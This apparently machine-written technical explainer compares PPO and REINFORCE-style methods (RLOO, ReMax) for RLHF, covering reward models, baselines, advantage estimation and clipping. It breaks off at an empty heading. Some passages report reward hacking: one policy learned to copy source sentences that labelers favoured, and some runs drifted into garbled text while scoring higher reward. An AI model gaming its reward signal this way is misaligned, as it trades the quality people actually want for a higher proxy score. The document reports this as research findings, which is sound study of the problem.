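# PPO and REINFORCE-style methods for training language models on human feedback

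## How reinforcement learning trains a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict which one they will choose, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher with that network. For several years the standard algorithm for this last step was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers had developed on simulated robots and video games. PPO needs another large network, the value model, to estimate partway through a response how well the finished response will score. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that the value model and most of PPO's other components are unnecessary for RLHF, and that REINFORCE,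 a simpler method from 1992, performs better with less computation. Other researchers have since defended the value model, provided that it is trained better than usual.

PPO and REINFORCE-style methods both use a limited number of sampled responses to estimate how the expected reward would change with the language model's parameters, then adjust the parameters to increase that reward. They differ in how they make the estimate and in how much they let the model change based on it.

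### The three stages of training

Given a prompt x, a language model produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written π. The probability it gives to the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens.

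The best-known version of the pipeline is the one that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with supervised fine-tuning: contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 training prompts in all. For the second stage, on 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each. The team then took the fine-tuned model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number r(x,y), and trained this reward model on every pair in the rankings. Where people preferred response y_w to response y_l, the loss is

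loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is the predicted log odds that people will prefer the higher-scoring response, so a gap of 1 means the reward model predicts a 73% chance that they will. The loss depends only on these gaps, which makes the zero point arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

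Preference rewards of this kind are noisy because the reward model is predicting judgements on which people often disagree. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on some of the contractors' judgements correctly predicted those contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining contractors' choices 69.6% of the time.

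The third stage is the reinforcement learning, and it needs prompts but no further human labels (31,000 prompts in this case). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates the policy. What it maximises is the score minus a penalty:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The log ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name. The coefficient β scales the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-training methods, used β = 0.05 for most of its PPO runs, so a log ratio of 20 lowered the reward by one point. A 100-token response reaches that ratio if the policy makes each token about 22% more probable than the reference model does.

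*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) explains that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. The earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) relied on the penalty alone to keep text coherent and on topic in its style tasks, where people judged only whether a continuation had a quality such as cheerfulness.

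### The policy gradient

Fix a prompt, and let θ stand for the policy's parameters. The expected reward is a sum over every possible response:

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y|x) R(x,y)

Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. Its gradient, the direction in which to change θ, has the same problem: it is a sum of ∇π(y|x) R(x,y) over all y, and a sum is only easy to estimate by sampling if each term carries the probability of drawing it. The log-derivative trick supplies that probability. By the chain rule ∇log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π ∇log π, and

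∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) = E[ R(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the policy, and a batch of samples can estimate it. In words: for each sampled response, find the change in parameters that would make it more probable, and take a step of that kind in proportion to its reward. (R itself contains log π and so also depends on θ. Differentiating it adds the term −β E[∇log π], which is zero for the reason given next.)

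A batch of rewards that are all positive would push up the probability of every response in it, good and bad, and leave the sorting to chance. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

E[ b ∇log π(y|x) ] = b Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b Σ_y ∇π(y|x)

= b ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. The argument requires that b not depend on the sampled response, though it may depend on the prompt or on other samples. Williams (1992) proved the general result under this condition in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, and gave the name REINFORCE to every update of the form learning rate × (reward − baseline) × ∇log probability.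 He suggested using a running average of past rewards as the baseline, but noted that his analysis offered no basis for choosing between baselines, since all of them give the correct gradient on average.

### Bias and variance

A baseline changes how far a single estimate lands from that average. For example, a policy might have only two possible responses, A with reward 10 and B with reward 9. Its one parameter, θ, sets the probability of A through the logistic function, and each response currently has probability 0.5. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (10 − 9) = +0.25, so θ should rise a little to make A more common. The table gives the estimate from one sampled response under three schemes.

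| Weight on the sampled response | Estimate if A comes up | Estimate if B comes up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, no baseline | +5.0 | −4.5 | +0.25 |
| Reward minus a baseline of 9.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Prediction (9.2 for A, 9.6 for B) minus 9.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Without a baseline the average is correct and any one estimate is nearly useless. Whenever B comes up, the update makes B more likely, by a step eighteen times too large. This is variance, and more samples cure it: the typical error is 4.75 for one response and falls with the square root of the number, so it takes about 360 responses to bring the error down to the size of the gradient. A baseline of 9.5 gets there with one. (The perfect cancellation is an artefact of having two equally likely responses. With a real policy a good baseline removes part of the noise.)

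In the last row, a network's prediction replaces the observed reward and ranks the two responses in the wrong order. The estimate no longer varies, but it always points in the wrong direction. This error is bias, and more samples won't remove it. Real prediction errors are mostly milder than a reversed ranking, and a small bias can be worthwhile if it removes a lot of variance. Whether it is worthwhile in preference training depends on how noisy the gradient is to begin with and how good the network's predictions are, and the two camps disagree about both.

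### One action or many

The derivation above treats the whole response as one action. The policy sees a prompt, emits y and collects R(x,y), and that is the end of the episode. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The other way to model generation is to treat each token y_t as an action, which the policy takes in a state s_t made up of the prompt and the tokens so far. Since log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, the gradient splits up by token, and each token can have a weight of its own:

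whole response: (R(x,y) − b) Σ_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t)

token by token: Σ_t (G_t − b(s_t)) ∇log π(y_t|s_t)

G_t, the return, is the sum of the rewards from token t onwards. Earlier rewards drop out because the token cannot have influenced them.

Treating each token as a separate action helps less than one might expect in preference training, because the reward model scores only the finished response. Stiennon and colleagues state this explicitly, and they apply no discount for delay, so the final score counts in full for every token. Only the KL penalty is applied during the response, in a small amount at each token. G_t is therefore the same final score at every position, minus the remaining KL penalties, and doesn't indicate which tokens contributed to the score. Any benefit from token-level modelling has to come from b(s_t), a baseline that changes as the response is generated. The value model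 provides this baseline. In the notation of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the value model V predicts the expected return of an incomplete response, and the advantage of a token is G_t − V(s_t).

Published methods do not consistently treat the problem as either a bandit or a sequence of token choices. Ouyang and colleagues describe their environment as a bandit but apply the KL penalty at each token and train a value model. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that the next state is always the old text plus the new token, so nothing in the environment is uncertain. They argue for treating the problem fully as a bandit, with only a prompt, a response and a score. Their description of the environment is correct, but it leaves open whether a baseline that changes from token to token would reduce the noise, because the value model deals with uncertainty about which tokens the policy will generate next.

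### What separates PPO from plain REINFORCE

PPO differs from REINFORCE in four ways, each of which can be changed independently. Much of the confusion in the literature comes from comparisons that change several at once.

1. PPO learns its baseline. The value model of Stiennon and colleagues was as large as the policy, had separate parameters, and started as a copy of the reward model. PPO can therefore require four large models in memory: policy, reference model, reward model and value model. REINFORCE makes do with a running average, or, in the variants called RLOO and GRPO, with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

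2. PPO bootstraps, which means that it lets the value model's later predictions stand in for part of the observed reward. Suppose that the final score is 5, with no KL charge, and that the value model predicts 2 up to a certain token and 5 after it. With the observed reward alone, that token and every token before it get a weight of 3, and the later ones get 0. With full bootstrapping a token's weight is the change in the prediction across it, so the one token gets 3 and all the others get 0. The credit is sharper, and it is only as good as the predictions. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture. According to *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which introduced the formula, λ = 1 adds no bias however poor the value model is, and a lower λ adds bias only when the value model is inaccurate.

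3. PPO clips. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of data, although after the first step the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. Clipping removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, away from its value under that older policy. It is a different restraint from the KL penalty, which refers to the frozen starting point and which both PPO and REINFORCE use.

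4. PPO treats each token as an action, and plain REINFORCE treats the response as one.

With λ = 1, the value model serves only as a baseline, without bootstrapping. Ahmadian and colleagues test this case as "vanilla policy gradient", which also treats each token as an action and omits clipping. Comparing it with PPO gives evidence about bootstrapping and clipping. REINFORCE has neither the learned baseline nor token-level actions, so comparing vanilla policy gradient with it gives evidence about their combined effect. Because vanilla policy gradient still trains a value model, outperforming PPO would not be evidence against value models.

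These pieces were developed at very different times. Williams derived REINFORCE for small networks of randomly firing units, and included a version in which a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as with a language model's response. In the 2010s researchers applied reinforcement learning to machine translation, at first using automatic scores such as BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) as the reward. Ziegler and colleagues trace this work from Ranzato in 2015 to Kreutzer in 2018, who used human ratings. Schulman and colleagues published PPO in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games, but not on language. OpenAI teams then used PPO to train language models on human preferences: Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2, Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 on GPT-3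 at 175 billion. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues asked whether an algorithm first tested on robots and games suited a policy that starts out as a fluent language model.

### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

Much of the later evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, where the result of a program's check replaces the reward model's score. In mathematics and programming, the program can check a response by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests. The policy gradient is the same, and every algorithm discussed here runs with either kind of reward, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. However, there are several reasons not to assume that a result with one kind of reward holds for the other.

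A checker typically gives a reward of 0 or 1, while a reward model gives graded scores that almost never tie. Lambert notes that estimates of the return vary more when rewards are sparse in this way. Ties also matter for methods that use the average reward of a group of responses to one prompt as the baseline. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, a group of eight responses contains no success 43% of the time. Every reward then equals the baseline, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A learned baseline does not have this problem, so comparisons of the two kinds of baseline could give different results on mathematics than on chat.

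Response length also matters. Stiennon and colleagues trained on summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, whereas Lambert puts the answers of reasoning models at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. Spreading one score evenly over the tokens is a minor imprecision in a 40-token answer but may be a serious one in a 40,000-token answer, where a value model that could locate the decisive step would be much more useful. The premise of the bandit argument also no longer holds in agent tasks, where the model runs code or browses the web between stretches of text, because the next state then depends on what the tool returns as well as on the token just written.

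Lambert also reports that many people who train on verifiable rewards turn the KL penalty off entirely. This is dangerous with preference rewards, because the score is a learned approximation that gets worse as the policy moves away from the responses it was fitted to. Ziegler and colleagues saw this when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Labelers compared two policies, and 71% of the time they preferred the one whose reward model kept receiving fresh comparisons over the one whose reward model had seen only the original model's output. Even with fresh labels, the reward was not trustworthy. The summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred the results to summaries written by people, possibly because some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. A policy that scores higher on a sound automatic check is solving more problems, though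 some checks have flaws, such as tests that miss a bug. A higher score from a reward model shows only that the algorithm is better at optimising that score, so whether people prefer its responses has to be measured separately.

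## The case for PPO's value model, advantage estimation and clipping

PPO's defenders argue that each part it adds to plain REINFORCE solves a problem that REINFORCE leaves open, and that people who find PPO unreliable have often missed a detail it depends on. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Reddit summarisation experiment of Stiennon and colleagues, using a preference reward and open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and released their code and settings. The walkthrough below uses their settings, because both claims are easier to judge against a concrete run.

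### One training step

The policy first generates one summary for each of 512 posts, and the program stores the probability the policy assigned to each token. These probabilities come from π_old, the policy as it was when it generated the batch. The reward model then gives each finished summary a single score.

PPO charges the KL penalty token by token. The reward for token t is

r_t = −β log( π_old(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t) )

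and the last token also receives the score r(x,y). Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05.

The value model reads the same text and outputs V(s_t), its prediction of the return G_t, at every position. The program uses the rewards and predictions to compute an advantage A_t for every token, which it holds fixed while it updates the two networks. PPO makes four passes over the 512 summaries. Each pass makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, and moves the value model's predictions closer to the actual returns. The program then discards the batch and generates a new one. A full run of a million summaries takes about 1,950 of these rounds and goes through the pool of 116,722 posts between eight and nine times.

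*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* points out that updating the value model before computing the advantages would add bias. In its extreme example, a value model that had already fitted the batch perfectly would leave no prediction errors, so the policy gradient would be zero.

The value model learns by ordinary regression. Its loss is

L_value = average over tokens of ( V(s_t) − V̂_t )²

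where V̂_t is the target. One choice of target is the observed return G_t. Another is the old prediction plus the advantage, which mixes the observed reward with later predictions. The same 2015 paper tried both on its control tasks and saw no difference in performance.

Many implementations also clip this loss, as Huang and colleagues do. The version Lambert prints computes the squared error twice, with the new prediction and with that prediction held within 0.2 of its old value, and takes the larger error. Once a prediction has moved more than 0.2 towards its target, moving it further on this batch no longer reduces the loss.

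### Computing the advantages

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the error in each prediction, judged one token later:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the value model's prediction of future reward before token t, and V(s_{t+1}) is its prediction after it. Subtracting the first from the second and adding any reward received in between gives an estimate of how much the token improved the expected total reward. No reward remains after the last token, so the next prediction is set to zero. A discount factor γ below 1 would make later rewards count for less. Lambert explains that nearly all RLHF implementations set γ to 1, because the score applies to the whole response and discounting would reduce the credit given to early tokens for no good reason.

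The advantage adds up these errors from token t to the end of the response, with shrinking weights:

A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Suppose that a response has four tokens, that the final reward is 1, and that the value model's predictions before the four tokens are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. With γ = 1 and the KL penalty left out, the sums come to:

| Token | Prediction before it | One-step error δ (the advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
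|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before the token (1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the first). The final reward is higher than every prediction, so all four tokens become more probable, including the second, after which the prediction fell. At λ = 0 the second token's advantage is −0.1, so it becomes less probable. Huang and colleagues use λ = 0.95, which gives nearly the same advantages as λ = 1 on a response this short.

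The final reward counts for less in the first token's advantage as responses get longer. Its weight is λ^(T−1), where T is the number of tokens. With λ = 0.95, that is 0.86 for four tokens, about 0.05 for 60, and less than 0.0001 for 200. The value model's predictions at later tokens make up the rest. In a 60-token summary, about 95% of the return estimated for the first token therefore comes from the value model and 5% from the reward model's score.

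This is a defect if the predictions are poor. The 2015 paper argues for accepting it because exact predictions would make the later errors useless. If V were right everywhere, δ_{t+1} and all the errors after it would average zero whichever token the policy chose at position t. They would add only noise from later choices, so cutting them off would do no harm. With imperfect predictions, the best λ is a compromise between bias and noise, which the paper looked for by experiment. Values of 0.92 to 0.98 gave the fastest learning at balancing a pole on a cart, and 0.96 to 0.99 worked best for a simulated two-legged walker. The paper reports that the bias at λ = 0 was prohibitive.

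The walker, however, earned reward for forward speed every hundredth of a second, so a window of twenty or so steps (roughly what λ = 0.95 gives) contained plenty of real reward. For a summary, a twenty-token window near the start contains only small KL penalties and the value model's prediction. The robot results therefore don't establish what λ should be for language models with preference rewards, and the case for 0.95 depends on how accurate the value model's predictions are.

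### The clipped update

From the second of the four passes on, the batch comes from an older version of the policy. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

ρ_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t)

If the new policy gives a token twice the probability that the old one did, the token counts double, because the new policy would produce it twice as often in that position. This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. It becomes unreliable when the ratios stray far from 1, so Schulman and colleagues limited what the policy can gain from large ratios. PPO maximises

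L_clip = average over tokens of min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t )

The function clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) returns ρ_t if it lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise returns the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the token no longer contributes a gradient. If its advantage is negative, the gradient disappears once the probability falls below 0.08. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if a token with positive advantage has dropped from 0.10 to 0.07, it is outside the clipping limits, but the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the token keeps its full gradient and training can raise its probability again.

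Even with clipping, this token's probability can pass 0.12, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can move it further. On the first gradient step after generation, every ratio is exactly 1, so the gradient is identical to the ordinary policy gradient with the same advantages. Clipping can have an effect only when a batch is reused for a second step.

The idea behind clipping comes from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, which caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. Enforcing the cap requires computationally intensive second-order calculations. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for an alternative to clipping, as its title suggests, but still gives the usual justification for it, which is that clipping approximates the trust region without those calculations.

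Schulman and colleagues combined the clipped policy objective and the value loss into one objective, L_clip − c₁ L_value, plus an optional bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. The coefficient c₁ balances policy training against value training when the two models share parameters. When they are separate networks, as in the work of Stiennon and colleagues, the policy's gradient doesn't depend on c₁.

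### What the extra parts are for

The value model estimates a baseline for each prompt, so PPO needs only one response per prompt. Suppose the reward model typically gives about 1 to responses to one prompt and about 5 to responses to another. If the baseline were a running average of 3, nearly every response to the first prompt would look bad and nearly every response to the second would look good. A value model that has learned to predict different rewards for the two prompts removes most of this noise. RLOO and GRPO remove it too, but they need several responses to the same prompt. A batch of 512 responses can cover 512 prompts with PPO, but only 128 with a method that compares four responses per prompt.

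The robot experiments in the 2015 paper provide some evidence for this benefit. When a simulated biped had to learn to get up off the ground, using a value model worked better than using a baseline based only on the number of steps elapsed, at both settings of λ tested. RLOO and GRPO use a stronger baseline than that, the average reward of several attempts from the same starting point, so the result is better evidence for having a good baseline than for learning one.

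A second claimed benefit of the value model is that it helps assign credit to individual tokens. Without one, the noise in each token's weight grows with the length of the response. With one, the estimate of the final reward can change as soon as a token appears. Huang and colleagues describe the trained value model as effectively a reward model for every token. In the worked example, the value model singles out the second token, but only at low λ. At λ = 1, every advantage still contains the whole final reward, so assigning credit precisely to individual tokens requires bootstrapping.

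Clipping is meant to let PPO use each batch more than once. Generating text is slow, and Lambert describes it as a much tighter bottleneck for reasoning models because their answers are long. If later gradient steps are as useful as the first, taking four per batch instead of one achieves the same progress with a quarter of the generated text. Schulman and colleagues reported that repeated steps without restraint often led to "destructively large policy updates", and on their simulated robots the average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Lambert puts common practice for language models at one to four steps per batch. When there is only one step and the policy being updated is the one that generated the text, there is no batch reuse for clipping to support.

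Finally, PPO has a record of use in successful systems. Lambert says it played a foundational part in OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2, and that it was widely known that ChatGPT's training used a variant of PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) states that PPO produced both ChatGPT and Claude, although it cites the chat website for Claude rather than a technical report. The evidence is firmer for InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues published the method. This record is good evidence that PPO can work on very large models with preference rewards, but weak evidence for any one component, because a success with all the components in place doesn't show how much each contributed.

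### The details that a working PPO needs

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details. Nineteen concern the data, the general set-up, supervised fine-tuning or the reward model, and REINFORCE would need most of those too. A few directly concern PPO's own components.

Huang and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues, start the value model as a copy of the reward model. Citing earlier work, they say that this greatly improves the policy's first gradients and reduces its drift during training. This is plausible because a reward model has already learned what people like in a finished summary. But its loss applied only at the end token (the special token that closes a response), so its outputs at other tokens were never trained, and almost all of them are negative. For one summary, the outputs begin at −4.87 after the first word. Near the end, they jump from −3.93 to −1.83 and then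 to 0.24 as the policy adds the word "alone" and a question mark, and the output at the end token is 0.65. With full bootstrapping, advantages computed from this initial value model would credit "alone" and the question mark with about two points each and give most earlier tokens little credit.

Training has to correct these initial predictions. With value clipping at 0.2, a prediction that starts five points off needs roughly 25 of the run's 1,950 or so batches to close the gap. The bad start therefore needn't ruin a run of this length, but the early updates at λ = 0.95 use unreliable predictions.

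The reward model's score is meaningful only at an end token, so a summary that reaches the length limit without one has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give such summaries a fixed reward of −1, following what they believe Stiennon and colleagues did. This keeps arbitrary numbers out of the training signal and is supposed to teach the policy to finish. But whether −1 acts as a penalty depends on how complete summaries score. The reward model's scores are shifted so that the human-written summaries average zero, yet in two examples that Huang and colleagues print, complete summaries from the supervised model score −3.4 and −4.0. For those two posts, an unfinished summary would have received a higher reward than the complete one.

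A related mistake can happen earlier, during fine-tuning. Programmers often use the end token as padding to make the texts in a batch equal in length. The fine-tuning loss excludes padding, so it also excludes the end token that marks where a text stops, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token.

They also switch off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so the ratio ρ_t isn't 1 even before the policy has changed. Clipping then responds to these random differences, and the KL penalty also becomes unreliable.

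Advantage normalisation, or whitening, subtracts the mean of the advantages in each minibatch and divides by their standard deviation. The step size then no longer depends on whether the reward model's scores span two points or twenty, and each update raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. Huang and colleagues treat this as standard but consider normalising the rewards optional. When they tested reward normalisation, the summaries became shorter and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred them less often. There was little difference among summaries of similar length, so reward normalisation seems mostly to have changed how much the model wrote.

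With these details in place, PPO was not especially hard to tune. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for all three training stages and all model sizes, without searching for a better one, and their larger models still outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### Whether a failed PPO is a badly configured PPO

Xu and colleagues asked why PPO, reportedly used to train the best-known commercial assistants, often lost to direct preference optimisation (DPO) on academic benchmarks. DPO trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They suspected that the academic implementations of PPO were at fault, and tested this by adding three changes one after another to a baseline with a batch size of 64: advantage normalisation, a larger batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. They ran the tests on chat, with a preference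 reward, and on programming problems, with a verifiable reward of 10 points for a program that passed all the tests and zero otherwise.

| Training | Chat, 7B model: score from a separate reward model | Introductory programming problems, 34B model: share solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
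| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On the programming problems, baseline PPO solved fewer than half as many as the model it started from, but PPO with three adjustments beat that model. Someone who had run only the baseline would have concluded that PPO damages language models. PPO's defenders argue more generally that researchers should check the batch size, the normalisation and the rest of the set-up before counting a bad result against the algorithm.

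The same table gives the three adjustments much less support for preference rewards. Baseline PPO had already achieved 0.174 of the eventual 0.186 gain on chat, so better settings had little to fix. The gain is measured by another reward model's score, which could have missed improvements that people would notice, but the chat results show nothing like the collapse on programming. The three adjustments also don't change how the value model is trained, and all of them could be used with REINFORCE. The experiment shows that PPO is sensitive to its settings, at least with sparse verifiable rewards, but it doesn't show whether the value model is worth having.

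The inference is also hard to refute, because someone can always name a setting that wasn't tried. Some poor results have other explanations. Even with all three adjustments, the 7-billion-parameter programming model scored 29.4% on the introductory problems after PPO, compared with 30.0% before. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs of Huang and colleagues went badly wrong. The policy moved very far from the reference model and began to run its words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Yet these two runs reached a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty was subtracted. PPO had optimised the reward it was given, and the fault lay with the reward model, which agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons.

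## The case for REINFORCE with sampled baselines

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO's extra parts solve problems that are serious for a robot controller with random starting parameters, but minor for a policy that is already a fluent language model. PPO's defenders blame its failures on poor settings, but this objection would hold even with the best settings. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar view four months earlier in *ReMax*. Both groups were writing about preference rewards.

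### Four premises

The argument of Ahmadian and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The policy starts strong. After pre-training and supervised fine-tuning it puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so its gradient estimates should be much less noisy than those of a policy that starts by acting at random.
2. Bootstrapping reduces noise at the price of bias. If there is little noise to remove, replacing the observed reward with a value model's predictions adds bias for almost no gain.
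3. Training moves the policy slowly. It stays close to the version that generated the batch, so the destructive updates that clipping guards against rarely happen.
4. The reward model scores only whole responses. Partial responses have no true reward of their own, so the algorithm can treat the whole response as one action.

If all four hold, REINFORCE with a cheap baseline should do as well as PPO.

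To support the first premise, Ahmadian and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of a Llama-7B model fine-tuned on dialogue. After the first token, the model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. On this basis, they attribute earlier researchers' failures with REINFORCE on language tasks to policies that started from random or weak parameters.

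But concentrated token probabilities don't guarantee low-variance gradients. If the likeliest token has a 60% chance at every position, the chance of getting it 40 times in a row is about one in 750 million, so the policy still produces many different responses to the same prompt. The variance depends on how much the reward model's scores for those responses differ, which can't be determined from the token probabilities alone.

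Li and colleagues found a lot of noise even when training started from a strong model. When they trained OPT-1.3B, a small pre-trained model, by REINFORCE without a baseline, the gradients were far larger than with one, and the policy ended up with lower rewards. For the larger Llama-2-7B, rewards in a single minibatch ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full pass through the prompts they still ranged from −8.125 to 7.56. They attribute much of this spread to the prompts. For example, a request for a short story about a friend and a question about New Zealand's capital produce very different distributions of reward.

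The two findings are compatible if most of the noise comes from differences between prompts. A baseline that adapts to the prompt would then remove most of that noise, leaving little for bootstrapping to reduce. So the argument depends on the baseline as much as on starting from a strong model.

The argument against bootstrapping applies only to λ below 1, so doing without the value model altogether also requires showing that something that needs less compute can supply a comparable baseline. Li and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. Predicting the final reward is useful when the reward itself is slow to obtain, as in an hour-long game of StarCraft II. A language model with fewer than 7 billion parameters can usually write a response and get it scored within ten seconds, so the algorithm can sample the reward instead of predicting it. This reason is weaker for reasoning models because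 their answers are so long.

Whether the policy changes slowly, as the argument assumes, depends partly on how much training is done on each batch. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps per batch, whereas Huang and colleagues made four full passes over each batch, which gives the policy more room to drift.

A defender of PPO can argue the opposite, that a value model has the most to contribute when the only reward comes at the end of the response. Whole-response training loses nothing only if the value model's predictions partway through are too inaccurate to help, or if the help is too small to matter.

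### Baselines that need no training

The cheapest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training:

b = (1/S) Σ_s R(x_s, y_s)

where S is the number of training steps. It costs one stored number and no extra responses. Its weakness is that it is the same for every prompt. It also lags behind the policy, because it includes rewards from early in training, when the responses were worse.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) adapts to the prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues took it from a 2019 workshop paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling. The policy writes k responses to each prompt, and each one's baseline is the average reward of the others:

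A_i = R_i − b_i, where b_i = (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

gradient = (1/k) Σ_i A_i ∇log π(y_i|x)

This baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the policy draws the k responses independently and b_i comes only from the others:

E[ b_i ∇log π(y_i|x) ] = E[b_i] × E[ ∇log π(y_i|x) ] = E[b_i] × 0 = 0

Including the response's own reward breaks the independence, though the damage is slight. The average of all k rewards is m = (R_i + (k−1) b_i)/k, and therefore

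R_i − m = ((k−1)/k) (R_i − b_i)

Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the gradient keeps its direction and a higher learning rate can make up the difference.

An average of a few rewards is noisy. If the rewards for one prompt have variance σ², a perfect baseline would give each advantage a variance of σ², while the leave-one-out baseline with k responses gives σ² × k/(k−1). That is 2σ² with two responses, 1.33σ² with four and 1.14σ² with eight, so most of the improvement comes from the first few responses.

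With two responses, the RLOO gradient has a simple form:

gradient = ((R_1 − R_2)/2) × ( ∇log π(y_1|x) − ∇log π(y_2|x) )

With two sampled responses per prompt, REINFORCE makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues note that some earlier methods did this without weighting by the gap, so a small gap counted as much as a large one.

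ReMax, the method of Li and colleagues, needs only one additional response. For each prompt the policy writes a sampled response and a greedy one, in which it picks the likeliest token every time. The baseline is the greedy response's reward:

A = r(x, y) − r(x, y_greedy)

The greedy response doesn't depend on the random draw, so using its reward as the baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. But that reward isn't the average reward. If greedy responses tend to score higher than sampled ones, most advantages will be negative, and the baseline will leave more noise than an average would.

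Li and colleagues' proof that the greedy baseline reduces noise applies only to a policy with two possible responses, and only when the better one has a probability of at most one half or the rewards satisfy a further condition. Once the policy strongly favours the better response, the baseline can increase the noise. They consider this acceptable because slower learning at that stage may help keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues prefer RLOO because it trains on every response it generates, whereas ReMax uses the greedy response only for comparison.

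### How well ReMax worked

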